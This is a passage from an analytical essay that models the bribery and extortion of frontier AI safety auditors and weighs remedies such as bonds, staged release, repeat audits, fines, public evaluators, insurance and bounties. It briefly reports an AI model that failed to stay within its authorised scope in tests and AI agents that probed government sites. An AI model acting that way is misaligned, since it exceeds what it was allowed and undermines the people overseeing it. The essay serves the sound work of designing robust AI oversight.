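In the low case, a refusal delays the release by one month and affects 5% of revenue:

$70 billion × 1/12 × 0.05 = $0.29 billion

In the high case, it delays the release by three months and affects 20%:

$70 billion × 3/12 × 0.20 = $3.5 billion

With a one-in-five chance of punishment, the auditor would need a bond of about $1.5 billion in the low case and $17.5 billion in the high case.

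OpenAI's experience that autumn gives the 20% figure some support. Its sales surged after it launched GPT-6 in September, but by the end of November its run rate was nearly 20% below its internal target. The people cited by Hindustan Times blamed the shortfall largely on the poor reception of its next major model, GPT-6.2. NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check* puts the gap at about $12 billion a year. A single release can therefore make a large difference to a developer's income. But GPT-6.2 was disappointing rather than delayed, and the target may have been too optimistic. The gap also grew over time. If the effect of a delay grew steadily from nothing to 20% over three months, the developer would lose $1.75 billion, half as much as in the high case.

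Other losses could continue after the delay ended. Most of Anthropic's revenue depends on how much its customers use its models, so they can reduce their spending quickly. Its five largest customers provide about a quarter of its revenue, or 5% each on average. If one of them moved to a rival for a year, a developer with $70 billion in revenue would lose $3.5 billion in sales, as much as in the high case. Customers seem to respond to better offers. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* describes OpenAI regaining momentum with new models and lower prices while Anthropic's growth slowed. If the developer couldn't repair the model at all and lost 20% of its revenue for a year, it would lose $14 billion, and the bond would have to be $70 billion.

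### Revenue is not profit

A developer that loses a sale also saves the cost of serving the customer, so it loses less profit than revenue. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure and took in $16.3 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. If all of that spending rose and fell with sales, Anthropic would keep about 45 cents of each extra dollar. But many of its infrastructure costs are fixed, according to its prospectus, and a developer has to pay for a reserved data centre whether or not customers use it. Lost profit is therefore probably more than 45% of lost revenue.

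| | One month, 5% of revenue | Three months, 20% of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Gain if the developer saves no costs | $0.29bn | $3.5bn |
| Smallest sufficient bond | $1.5bn | $17.5bn |
| Gain if it keeps 45% of each sale | $0.13bn | $1.6bn |
| Smallest sufficient bond | $0.66bn | $7.9bn |

Operating margin is the wrong margin to use here, because it also deducts salaries, research and other costs that would continue during a delay. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin for the same period was only 10%, which would reduce the gains to $29 million and $350 million. OpenAI's was −109% from July to September, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). By that measure, OpenAI would gain more than a dollar from every dollar of sales it lost.

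### An auditor with $71 million at stake

METR's $71 million in funding commitments indicates only the scale of what a well-supported evaluator can raise. If another auditor posted a bond of that size and faced a one-in-five chance of punishment for a false approval, its expected loss from giving one would be $14.2 million. The developer would be willing to pay up to $290 million for that approval, even in the low case.

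Even if punishment were certain, the bond would be too small. The auditor would lose $71 million, which is less than a quarter of the developer's gain in the low case and about half of it if the developer keeps only 45% of each sale. A delay that affects 5% of revenue costs the developer about $9.6 million in sales a day. At a one-in-five chance of punishment, the bond could therefore prevent a bribe only if a refusal delayed the release by less than a day and a half. The same bond would be large enough for the compliance audit with five hidden violations.

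A gate would also let a corrupt auditor demand money from a developer whose model is safe. Polinsky and Shavell use "extortion" for an enforcer taking a payment not to frame an innocent person. If an auditor threatened to refuse a safe model and the delay would cost the developer $3.5 billion, a developer with equal bargaining power would pay $1.75 billion to avoid the delay. The threat is more believable if honest auditors often disagree, because a false refusal would then look like honest disagreement.

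Extortion also reduces the reward for good behaviour. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, offenders face an 11% chance of paying a $7,000 bribe, and innocent people face a 3.3% chance of paying the same amount to avoid being framed. A developer that expected to pay its auditor whether or not its model was safe would have less reason to spend money on safety. A bond that covers only false approvals would not deter this extortion.

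### What exposure would cost the developer

A developer would probably lose more than a trivial amount if people learned that it had bought a safety verdict. Customers might leave, regulators might intervene and investors might sell their shares. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a safety incident could lead to regulatory intervention and damage its reputation, even without any suggestion of bribery.

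Suppose exposure would reduce the developer's value by $10 billion. With a one-in-five chance of exposure, the expected penalty is $2 billion. That is almost seven times the gain in the low case, so the auditor would not need a bond to prevent a bribe. In the high case, the expected penalty would be $1.5 billion less than the gain, so the auditor would still need a $7.5 billion bond.

| Chance of punishment | Low-case bond, no client penalty | High-case bond, no client penalty | High-case bond, $10bn client penalty |
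|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $0.29bn | $3.5bn | None |
| 50% | $0.58bn | $7bn | None |
| 20% | $1.5bn | $17.5bn | $7.5bn |
| 4% | $7.3bn | $87.5bn | $77.5bn |

A loss of $10 billion is plausible for companies of this size. Anthropic was worth nearly $1.8 trillion at its debut, so both a $10 billion loss and the $17.5 billion loss that would make a bond unnecessary in the high case would be less than 1% of its value. By early December, its shares had already moved much more than that, falling below their offer price and then recovering to 45% above it. The plausibility of such losses is the best reason to think that a gate could work without an enormous bond.

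But if a fall in market value counts as a penalty for corruption, avoiding the fall that an honest refusal would cause has to count as part of the gain. With a one-in-five chance of exposure, being exposed would then have to reduce the developer's value by five times as much as the delay would. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that Anthropic's value as implied by prediction markets fell by about 4% after it reported slower growth, which he connects with a period when its models compared poorly with its rivals'. If a three-month delay did similar damage, exposure would have to cut the company's value by 20%. Investors might well react that strongly to proof that a developer had bribed a safety auditor, but a 1% fall would no longer be enough. Prediction markets are a rough guide, and a one-month delay would probably do much less harm.

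The people who decide to pay the bribe may also escape part of the loss. An executive who sells shares before the truth comes out keeps the benefit of the early release. The temptation to bribe could be strongest before a stock-market listing. OpenAI hoped to list in 2027, and its missed target had increased the pressure to improve its finances.

A dangerous model could also hurt the developer even if nobody discovered the bribe. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic expects it could face lawsuits over harm from its models and might not have adequate insurance. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) adds that, according to the prospectus, the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A developer that can't insure itself has more reason to be careful. If it saw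 a 1% chance that an unsafe model would cause an accident costing it $100 billion, releasing the model would carry an expected loss of $1 billion. In the low case, that is more than the early release would earn, so the developer would not want a false approval even for free.

This only works if the developer believes the auditor's warning. If the developer thought the chance of an accident was one in 10,000, the expected loss would be $10 million and the approval would still be worth buying. The developer also can't lose more than it owns. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, but a catastrophe could do far more damage than that, and other people would bear the rest.

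### Delays that developers chose

Developers sometimes accept delays that no law requires. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. If the model would have affected 5% of OpenAI's revenue, shelving it cost about $0.2 billion a month in lost sales.

Both companies had also interrupted training. In August, Axios reported a two-week pause in part of the training that prepares OpenAI's latest models for release. The Associated Press reported a wider pause in September, after OpenAI's agents had probed US government sites. Anthropic said in a 31 August post that for several weeks it had paused higher-risk parts of its reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error.

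These decisions suggest that a frontier developer will not release every model that brings in money, and that it can see a dangerous release as a bad bargain, as the example of the $100 billion accident would predict. They also make it less likely that an auditor would receive a corrupt offer, because a developer that already agrees with a refusal has no reason to pay for an approval.

The pauses are much weaker evidence of how large the offer would be when the developer and auditor disagree. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own tests and could choose when to release a replacement. Under a gate, an outside auditor might refuse a deployment because of tests the developer considered mistaken, and the auditor would decide when the delay ended. The pauses also followed public incidents, so the companies may have been trying to avoid stricter regulation or further embarrassment.

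The sacrifice may have been fairly small, too. GPT-6 had just brought OpenAI a surge in sales, and the company released a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Terra, in October. By December its revenue had stalled, and another delay would have been harder to explain to investors. A bond has to be large enough for the month when the developer is most desperate to release a model, even if the developer was patient a few months earlier.

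Anthropic may be reluctant to accept longer delays by itself. As Mowshowitz reads its prospectus, the company will accept evaluators inside it but thinks slowing development would do no good unless the whole industry did it. He also thinks the prospectus plays down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, so the company might do more than it tells investors. If a gate delayed every developer equally, each would lose fewer customers to rivals and have less to gain from corruption. If it delayed only one developer, the gain could be much closer to the high case.

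### When the developer pays the auditor

An auditor that the developer pays also has future fees to lose. Suppose those fees would bring in $5 million a year in profit indefinitely, which is worth $50 million today at a discount rate of 10%. If the developer would leave after a refusal, an auditor with a $71 million bond would lose $50 million for certain by refusing, compared with an expected loss of $14.2 million by approving. The bond would have to be $250 million for the expected loss to match the lost fees.

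The $71 million bond would fail this test if the auditor expected to make more than about $1.4 million a year in profit from the developer. If the contract could last only two more years, the limit would rise to about $8.2 million a year. One large developer could plausibly offer either amount for regular audits.

Lost fees can matter even when the auditor has no power over a release. For the published evaluation that would drive away one customer, the bond needed to prevent a bribe rises from $50 million to $300 million when $50 million in lost fees is added. In the high case of the gate, the same addition raises the bond only from $17.5 billion to $17.75 billion. An auditor's wish to keep a client may therefore be a bigger danger than a bribe in the audits that existed in 2026, but the bribe would matter much more under a gate.

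An evaluator that refuses fees, as METR did for its review of the Hugging Face attack, avoids this loss. The "soft pressure" that Saurous described can still affect it, but yielding to that pressure is very different from selling a verdict. Even if every evaluator has been honest so far, that record can't show how they would behave if developers needed their approval to deploy, because no American law has yet given a developer a reason to pay hundreds of millions of dollars for an approval.

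## What to change when no bond is large enough

An auditor with $71 million to lose can't guarantee a verdict that requires a $1.5 billion bond, let alone one that requires $17.5 billion. But the bond (B) is only one term in the honesty condition, q(B + F) ≥ G − r. A regulator can also shrink the developer's gain (G), make punishment more likely (q), fine the developer (F) or pay the auditor for reporting failings (r). The table shows the effect of several such changes, made one at a time, on the low and high cases for a deployment gate. The chance of punishment is one in five and the developer pays no penalty, except where the change being tested alters one of these.

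| Change | Smallest sufficient bond, low case | Smallest sufficient bond, high case |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.5bn | $17.5bn |
| Ten separate verdicts instead of one | $0.15bn each | $1.75bn each |
| A second team repeats one audit in five | $1.0bn | $12.5bn |
| A second team repeats every audit | $0.49bn | $5.8bn |
| The holder can always collect the bond | $1.2bn | $14bn |
| The developer faces a $2.1bn fine | None | $15.4bn |

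### Releasing a model in stages

If the developer releases its model to a tenth of its customers at a time and needs a new approval at each stage, each verdict is worth $350 million in the high case instead of $3.5 billion. In the low case, each is worth $29 million and requires a bond of about $145 million, roughly twice METR's funding commitments.

The saving depends on the developer having to corrupt each auditor separately. If the tenth auditor's bond is large enough that it would refuse a bribe, a developer that corrupts the ninth auditor gains only the value of the ninth stage, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier stage. But if one auditor gives all ten verdicts, the developer can secure the whole $3.5 billion with a single bribe. An auditor that could lose only one $1.75 billion bond would expect to lose $350 million, a tenth of what the developer would gain. Requiring it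 to post ten such bonds would bring the total back to $17.5 billion.

Later auditors may also make an honest mistake and miss the defect. If each has a 40% chance of doing so, a false approval at the first stage lets the model through about 1.7 stages on average. That approval is then worth $583 million, so the first auditor needs a $2.9 billion bond.

Releasing models in stages delays the safe ones too. If each stage lasts a week, the average customer waits four and a half weeks, which costs the developer in the high case about $1.2 billion in sales. Some dangers also don't depend on how many customers have the model. If a model could help someone build a biological weapon, releasing it to a tenth of the customers may be enough to cause a disaster.

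Faster audits would reduce the gain without exposing anyone to an unsafe model. If the developer in the high case spent one of the three months waiting for an auditor to examine its repairs, eliminating that wait would cut the gain to $2.3 billion and the bond to $11.7 billion.

### Making punishment more likely

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Hadfield and Clark suggest that governments check private regulators by auditing random samples of the activity they oversee, such as a bank's transactions, or by attacking systems to test the regulators' procedures. A government could check frontier auditors similarly, by repeating some of their audits. The table assumes that a repeat audit has an even chance of getting a corrupt auditor punished. Repeating one audit in five therefore raises the overall chance of punishment from 20% to 28%, and repeating all of them raises it to 60%.

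Even if punishment were certain, the high-case bond would have to be $3.5 billion. But a second team could overturn an approval by finding the defect, without having to prove corruption. Suppose it tests every model within two weeks of release and finds 90% of the defects that a corrupt auditor has hidden. The developer would usually get two weeks of extra sales, worth about $540 million, instead of three months. Its average gain would fall to about $830 million, so at a 60% chance of punishment, a $1.4 billion bond would be enough.

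The developer could try to bribe the second team as well, since its silence would be worth about $3 billion. Choosing the team at random shortly before the test would leave less time to arrange a deal. Recruiting people who can't work for developers would also help. The Gujarat experiment did something similar by using college staff who couldn't audit the same factories.

Koivula and Tlaie want assessors to have a protected channel for reporting attempted interference, with sanctions for companies that retaliate. An employee who has seen the test results or the messages can help prove corruption as well as reveal it. If three employees know about a false verdict and each has an independent 20% chance of exposing it successfully, the chance of punishment rises from 20% to 59%, and the high-case bond falls to $5.9 billion. But employees who fear the same boss may all stay quiet, so having three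 witnesses may help little more than having one.

Holding the bond for longer makes it easier to collect, but this is an expensive way to raise q. At an annual cost of 8%, holding the $14 billion bond in the table for five years would cost $5.6 billion, which is more than the approval is worth.

### Fining the developer

Under the European Union's AI Act, the maximum fine grows with the developer's turnover. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine for a provider of general-purpose AI models at 3% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year, or €15 million if that is higher. For a developer with $70 billion in turnover, the maximum is $2.1 billion. If the chance of punishment is one in five, the expected fine is $420 million, which exceeds the low-case gain, so the auditor doesn't need a bond. In the high case, the fine would have to reach 25% of turnover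 to make the bond unnecessary.

Combining the fine with staged release could also cover the high case, because each stage is worth only $350 million. This works only if the developer faces a separate fine for each false approval. A single fine for a deal covering all ten stages would be much too small.

Article 101 applies to a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules, withholds information or supplies misleading information, ignores certain measures the Commission has requested, or denies it access to a model for evaluation. The article doesn't mention bribing an auditor, but a developer might face a fine if it gave the Commission a false audit report in reply to a request. It might also have breached the duties described in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, which include adversarial testing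 and reducing systemic risks. If it had bribed a private auditor without breaking any of these rules, the article might not apply. The provider, not the auditor, would pay any fine.

Because negligence is enough, the Commission may find a breach easier to prove than the corrupt intent that regulators failed to establish in the Wirecard case. But the article also punishes developers that haven't bribed anyone, which can make a false verdict more valuable. If an honest audit would reveal an earlier breach and lead to the maximum fine, hiding the breach would raise the low-case gain from $290 million to $2.39 billion, far above the expected penalty. A law aimed at protecting audits could avoid this by reserving the heaviest fines for developers that corrupt or deceive an auditor.

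The actual fine may also be smaller, because the Commission has to consider proportionality and the breach's seriousness and duration. The EU's Court of Justice can also cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The choice of year matters for a fast-growing company. If its turnover in the relevant year was only $35 billion, the expected maximum fine would be $210 million, which doesn't cover even the low case.

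Stopping a developer's sales would be a heavier penalty. A developer with $70 billion in annual revenue would lose $17.5 billion from a three-month ban on all sales, exactly enough to cover the high case without a bond. Bova et al. (2024), in *Both eyes open*, doubt that governments would exclude a powerful AI company from its market. They point out that Microsoft still operates in markets where it faced legal action for anticompetitive behaviour. A ban would also hurt customers who depend on the developer's models, and they would lobby to have it lifted.

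### Paying auditors to report failings

A reward for reporting failings can replace part of the bond. An auditor with a $71 million bond would need a reward of about $276 million to stay honest in the low case and $3.49 billion in the high case.

Polinsky and Shavell warn that rewards can make it profitable to accuse innocent people. If s is the chance that someone exposes a false accusation, the accuser keeps the reward with probability 1 − s and otherwise pays a penalty. For an auditor that would lose its bond, lying pays if

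(1 − s)r > sB

If an auditor has posted a $71 million bond and a false refusal has a one-in-five chance of being exposed, any reward above $17.75 million gives the auditor a reason to invent failings. The reward needed to prevent bribery in the low case is more than 15 times as large. For a reward of that size to be safe, the authorities would have to expose about 80% of false refusals, which would be difficult where honest auditors often disagree.

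This is why Polinsky and Shavell keep the reward in their example at $638, although preventing bribery would take $8,000. If false accusations are harder to arrange and offenders can bargain bribes down, the best reward rises to $9,600. That stops bribery but lets enforcers extort $9,386 from each innocent person they can credibly threaten.

They advise against punishing that extortion, because an enforcer who can't safely take the money will report the innocent person and collect the reward instead, which harms the victim more. They acknowledge that this advice may fail if false accusations take effort to prepare. An auditor might have to fabricate test results before it could threaten a developer, and a penalty for extortion could discourage it from fabricating them.

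Rewards also affect how enforcers spend their time. Polinsky and Shavell expect them to neglect useful work that earns no reward. An AI auditor paid for each defect it finds might collect minor ones that are easy to document instead of developing better tests for serious ones.

Paying the auditor more for every audit avoids favouring refusals over approvals. At a 10% discount rate, about $140 million a year in extra profit, expected to continue indefinitely, would give the auditor another $1.4 billion to lose if exposure would end the contract. Together with its $71 million bond, that would be enough for the low case, but the audits would be extraordinarily expensive.

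### Vigilant incentives

Bounties can stop working once they have succeeded. Bova et al. show this in a model of 50 auditors and 50 AI companies, where both auditors and companies tend to copy peers that earn more. The companies compete to release new products and can move faster by skipping safety work. Each auditor chooses to be thorough or superficial. A thorough auditor catches 60% of unsafe companies but earns one unit less than a superficial one, which catches none. Companies know which kind of auditor they have before they decide how safe to be.

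The government can't tell the auditors apart, so it has to pay them based on outcomes. It could pay an auditor a bounty of 1.2 units for catching unsafe behaviour. Or it could pay every auditor 1.2 units and take the money back from any that miss unsafe behaviour they should have caught. Bova et al. call the first scheme an adversarial incentive and the second a vigilant incentive.

| How companies behave | Thorough auditor's profit with a bounty | Superficial auditor's profit with a bounty | Thorough auditor's profit with a vigilant incentive | Superficial auditor's profit with a vigilant incentive |
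|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe only if the auditor is thorough | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |

When companies act safely only under a thorough auditor, that auditor finds nothing wrong and never earns a bounty. It would do better to become superficial, and the companies would then go back to taking risks. With a vigilant incentive, the thorough auditor keeps its payment because the companies are safe, while a superficial auditor has to return it. The payment only has to be larger than the extra cost of being thorough. Mixing the two schemes can ruin this result, as bounties destabilised the whole system when they made up 20% of the incentive.

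The model assumes that audits are mandatory and that the government finds out whenever an auditor misses unsafe behaviour. The second assumption is optimistic for frontier AI, where a defect may stay hidden for years. The benefits are also smaller with ten AI companies than with 50, and there are few frontier developers.

The model also omits collusion. Bova et al. acknowledge that a company may be able to reward its auditor with more than the government offers if being first to market is valuable enough. In the honesty condition, the returnable payment works like a bond provided by the government. Its one advantage over an ordinary bond is that the government can take it back without proving that the auditor was corrupt. If that raised the chance of losing the payment to 50%, about $550 million would be enough to keep an auditor with a $71 million bond honest in the low case, and about $7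 billion would be needed in the high case. The government would have to pay those sums to honest auditors too.

Fining negligent auditors would cost taxpayers less. In another version of the model, a high enough penalty eliminates superficial audits for all but the lowest risks. But if thorough auditors are also likely to be fined, Bova et al. expect nobody to want the work.

### Pooling the fees

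Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies pay into a common fund run by an independent nonprofit. The nonprofit would decide which assessors qualify, choose among them, and pay them from the fund. Each company might contribute 0.05% of what it invests in general-purpose AI. At the time of the proposal, in 2025, that was about $10 million to $50 million for a leading company, which Koivula and Tlaie compare with the audit fees of large American companies. Assessors would have to stop working with the same company after a set period.

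If the fund also assigned auditors at random, as in the Gujarat experiment, auditors would not lose fees by refusing approval. This would help most with published evaluations and compliance audits, because bribery is the bigger danger when a deployment can't go ahead without the auditor's approval.

The fund would need protection from pressure by developers. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, provide the initial funding. If contributions remained voluntary, a developer that disliked the fund's assessors could threaten to stop paying. A compulsory levy would remove that threat, but the fund's managers would still have to be independent of the companies.

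The fund could also help pay for bonds. Five companies contributing $50 million each would provide $250 million a year, enough to cover the $120 million annual cost of a $1.5 billion bond but not the $1.4 billion annual cost of a $17.5 billion bond.

### Giving several auditors a veto

If every auditor on a panel can block a release, the developer has to bribe all of them. An auditor with a $71 million bond expects to lose $14.2 million by selling its vote, so 21 auditors would be enough in the low case. The high case would need 247, which is probably far more than the number of competent firms. Fewer might be enough if the auditors came from different firms and would struggle to keep a plot secret.

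Vetoes also stop safe models. If each auditor wrongly refuses 5% of safe models and their errors are independent, five auditors will together block 23% of safe models, and 21 auditors will block 66%. Each auditor could also extort money by threatening a veto. A majority vote would reduce both problems but make corruption cheaper.

### A public evaluator

A government could employ the evaluators itself. They would have no fees to lose, and a developer couldn't replace them with a more lenient firm. Britain took a step in this direction in 2023 when it created what is now the AI Security Institute. Hadfield and Clark note that its stated purpose includes publicly accountable evaluations, although Britain hasn't required developers to use them.

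Public employees can still take bribes. Suppose an official would lose $5 million in future pay and pension if someone exposed him, and would give up another $10 million to avoid prison. If his chance of punishment is one in five, his expected loss is $3 million, about a hundredth of what the developer would gain in the low case. The prospect of a well-paid job after he leaves office could also persuade him without a bribe. Several officials should therefore have to sign each approval, and the state should restrict where they can work after they leave office.

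Political pressure is a separate problem. Weil argues in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026) that a public body supervising private verifiers needs enough expertise to question their technical judgements and enough independence to resist powerful firms. A public evaluator would need the same qualities. A developer that couldn't bribe the evaluator's staff might still persuade ministers to cut the evaluator's budget or replace its director. The honesty condition doesn't include this pressure, because a minister may save the developer billions without anyone committing a punishable offence.

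In the model by Bova et al., a government regulator deters unsafe companies better than good private auditors who detect just as many of them. It also slows down harmless products, because it keeps checking where private auditors would give up. Someone who worries mainly about catastrophic AI models may accept that delay. The model assumes that the regulator can match the best private auditors' expertise, which may be difficult on government salaries.

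### Licensed private regulators

Under Hadfield and Clark's proposal, a government decides what results it wants, and private regulators compete to achieve them. Each AI company must hire a licensed regulator, which can write rules, monitor the company and, with the government's authority, collect fines. The company may switch to another. Hadfield and Clark expect competition to attract investment into better methods, such as automated attempts to break a model's safeguards.

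Regulators aren't meant to compete by being lenient. Each has to show that it achieves the results the government requires, and the government can suspend or revoke its licence if it doesn't. A regulator might also hold licences in several countries, which would give it more to lose. But the licence would have to be very valuable to prevent bribery. With a one-in-five chance of losing it and a 10% discount rate, a regulator would need an annual profit of about $146 million to resist a bribe in the low case, and $1.75 billion in the high case.

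A competitive market may keep profits well below those levels. Hadfield and Clark suggest that the government might limit each regulator's share of the market so that several can survive. The government could then close a bad one more easily, since others could take over its clients, but each regulator would also have less business to lose.

The bigger difficulty, as with Fathom's plan, is measuring results. Hadfield and Clark give the example of self-driving cars, for which a government could compare accident rates under different regulators. It can't compare rates of AI catastrophes if there have been none, so it would have to judge the regulators by their methods instead, which requires much of the expertise it had hoped to get from them.

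Weil shares Scholl's concern about lenient verifiers, but lawmakers are interested in verification schemes. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers that report to federal overseers. Connecticut has enacted a pilot programme that lets its consumer protection department approve up to five verification organisations.

### Compulsory insurance

Weil, a law professor, would make AI developers buy liability insurance and leave the safety assessment to the insurer. An insurer that overlooks a danger has to pay when the harm occurs, so nobody has to prove corruption, which is the hardest step in taking an auditor's bond. Weil points out that Underwriters Laboratories, which certifies the safety of electrical products, began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who lost money when buildings burned.

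Suppose an unsafe model has a 5% chance of causing $8 billion in insured damage. The insurer would expect to pay $400 million in claims, so it wouldn't cover the model for less. In the low case, the developer would rather fix the model than pay that much for a $290 million gain. In the high case, it would pay the premium and release the model anyway. Any victims would at least receive compensation, but the policy wouldn't prove to customers that the model was safe.

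The protection weakens when the damage exceeds the policy limit. Suppose an insurer's liability stops at $10 billion and a model has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the insurer expects to pay only $10 million, so it has almost no reason to refuse cover. Weil accepts that in such cases insurers would have no more at stake than a paid auditor. He notes that COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, far more than private insurers could cover.

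He suggests making insurers publish their risk assessments and holding them liable for false ones, while public officials continue to watch for extreme risks. Courts could also award punitive damages after a near miss, before a disaster destroyed the developer's ability to pay. For very large losses, he proposes that all frontier developers share the cost, as American nuclear operators do after an accident at any reactor. That would give each developer a reason to care about its rivals' safety. The government could cover some of the remaining losses, but that would protect victims more than it would deter the developer, since taxpayers would pay.

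An employee who approves a policy could take a secret payment and leave before any claim arrived, just as a partner in an audit firm could. But the insurer would bear the loss, so it has a strong reason to check its employees' work.

### AI risk bonds and fine-insured bounties

An AI risk bond is a loan, unlike the deposit that a bonded auditor posts. A developer sells the bond to investors, and an escrow agent holds their money. If the model causes a type of harm defined in the contract, the victims receive some or all of the money, and they can get it without waiting for a court to decide who was at fault. Otherwise the investors get their money back with interest. Investors demand a higher interest rate if they think the model is risky, which gives the developer a reason to make it safer.

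Risk bonds could increase the temptation to corrupt an auditor. Investors can't examine a frontier model, so they would rely on auditors' assessments. If a developer sold $10 billion of these bonds and a false assessment lowered the interest rate by three percentage points, the developer would save $300 million a year, slightly more than the gain in the low case. If the model caused harm, the investors would lose their money, but the auditor that misled them might lose nothing. An auditor could be required to buy some of the bonds, but its share would still be limited by what it could afford.

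Under a fine-insured bounty, whoever proves an offence receives the fine, and potential offenders must carry insurance so that they can pay it. Suppose the fine for buying a false verdict is $3.5 billion and an informer's case has an even chance of succeeding. Reporting is then worth $1.75 billion on average to anyone with the evidence, so the developer would have to pay each of them at least that much to keep quiet. Paying two potential informers would use up the whole gain in the high case.

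The bounty could work better for employees than for the auditors in the model by Bova et al. An employee who already knows about a bribe doesn't need to invest in tests, so the threat of being reported remains even when there are few offences to report. The insurer would have to pay the fine, so it would also have a reason to watch the developer. But if it watched badly and charged every developer the same premium, the developer would bear little of the cost of its own corruption.

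A developer might also arrange for an accomplice to report the bribe first and return the bounty. To prevent that, the state could keep part of the fine, but informers would then earn less. False accusations are a greater danger. With $3.5 billion available, forged evidence with even a 1% chance of success would have an expected payoff of $35 million. Requiring informers to post a deposit would discourage forgers, but it could also deter a junior employee who had real evidence and little money.
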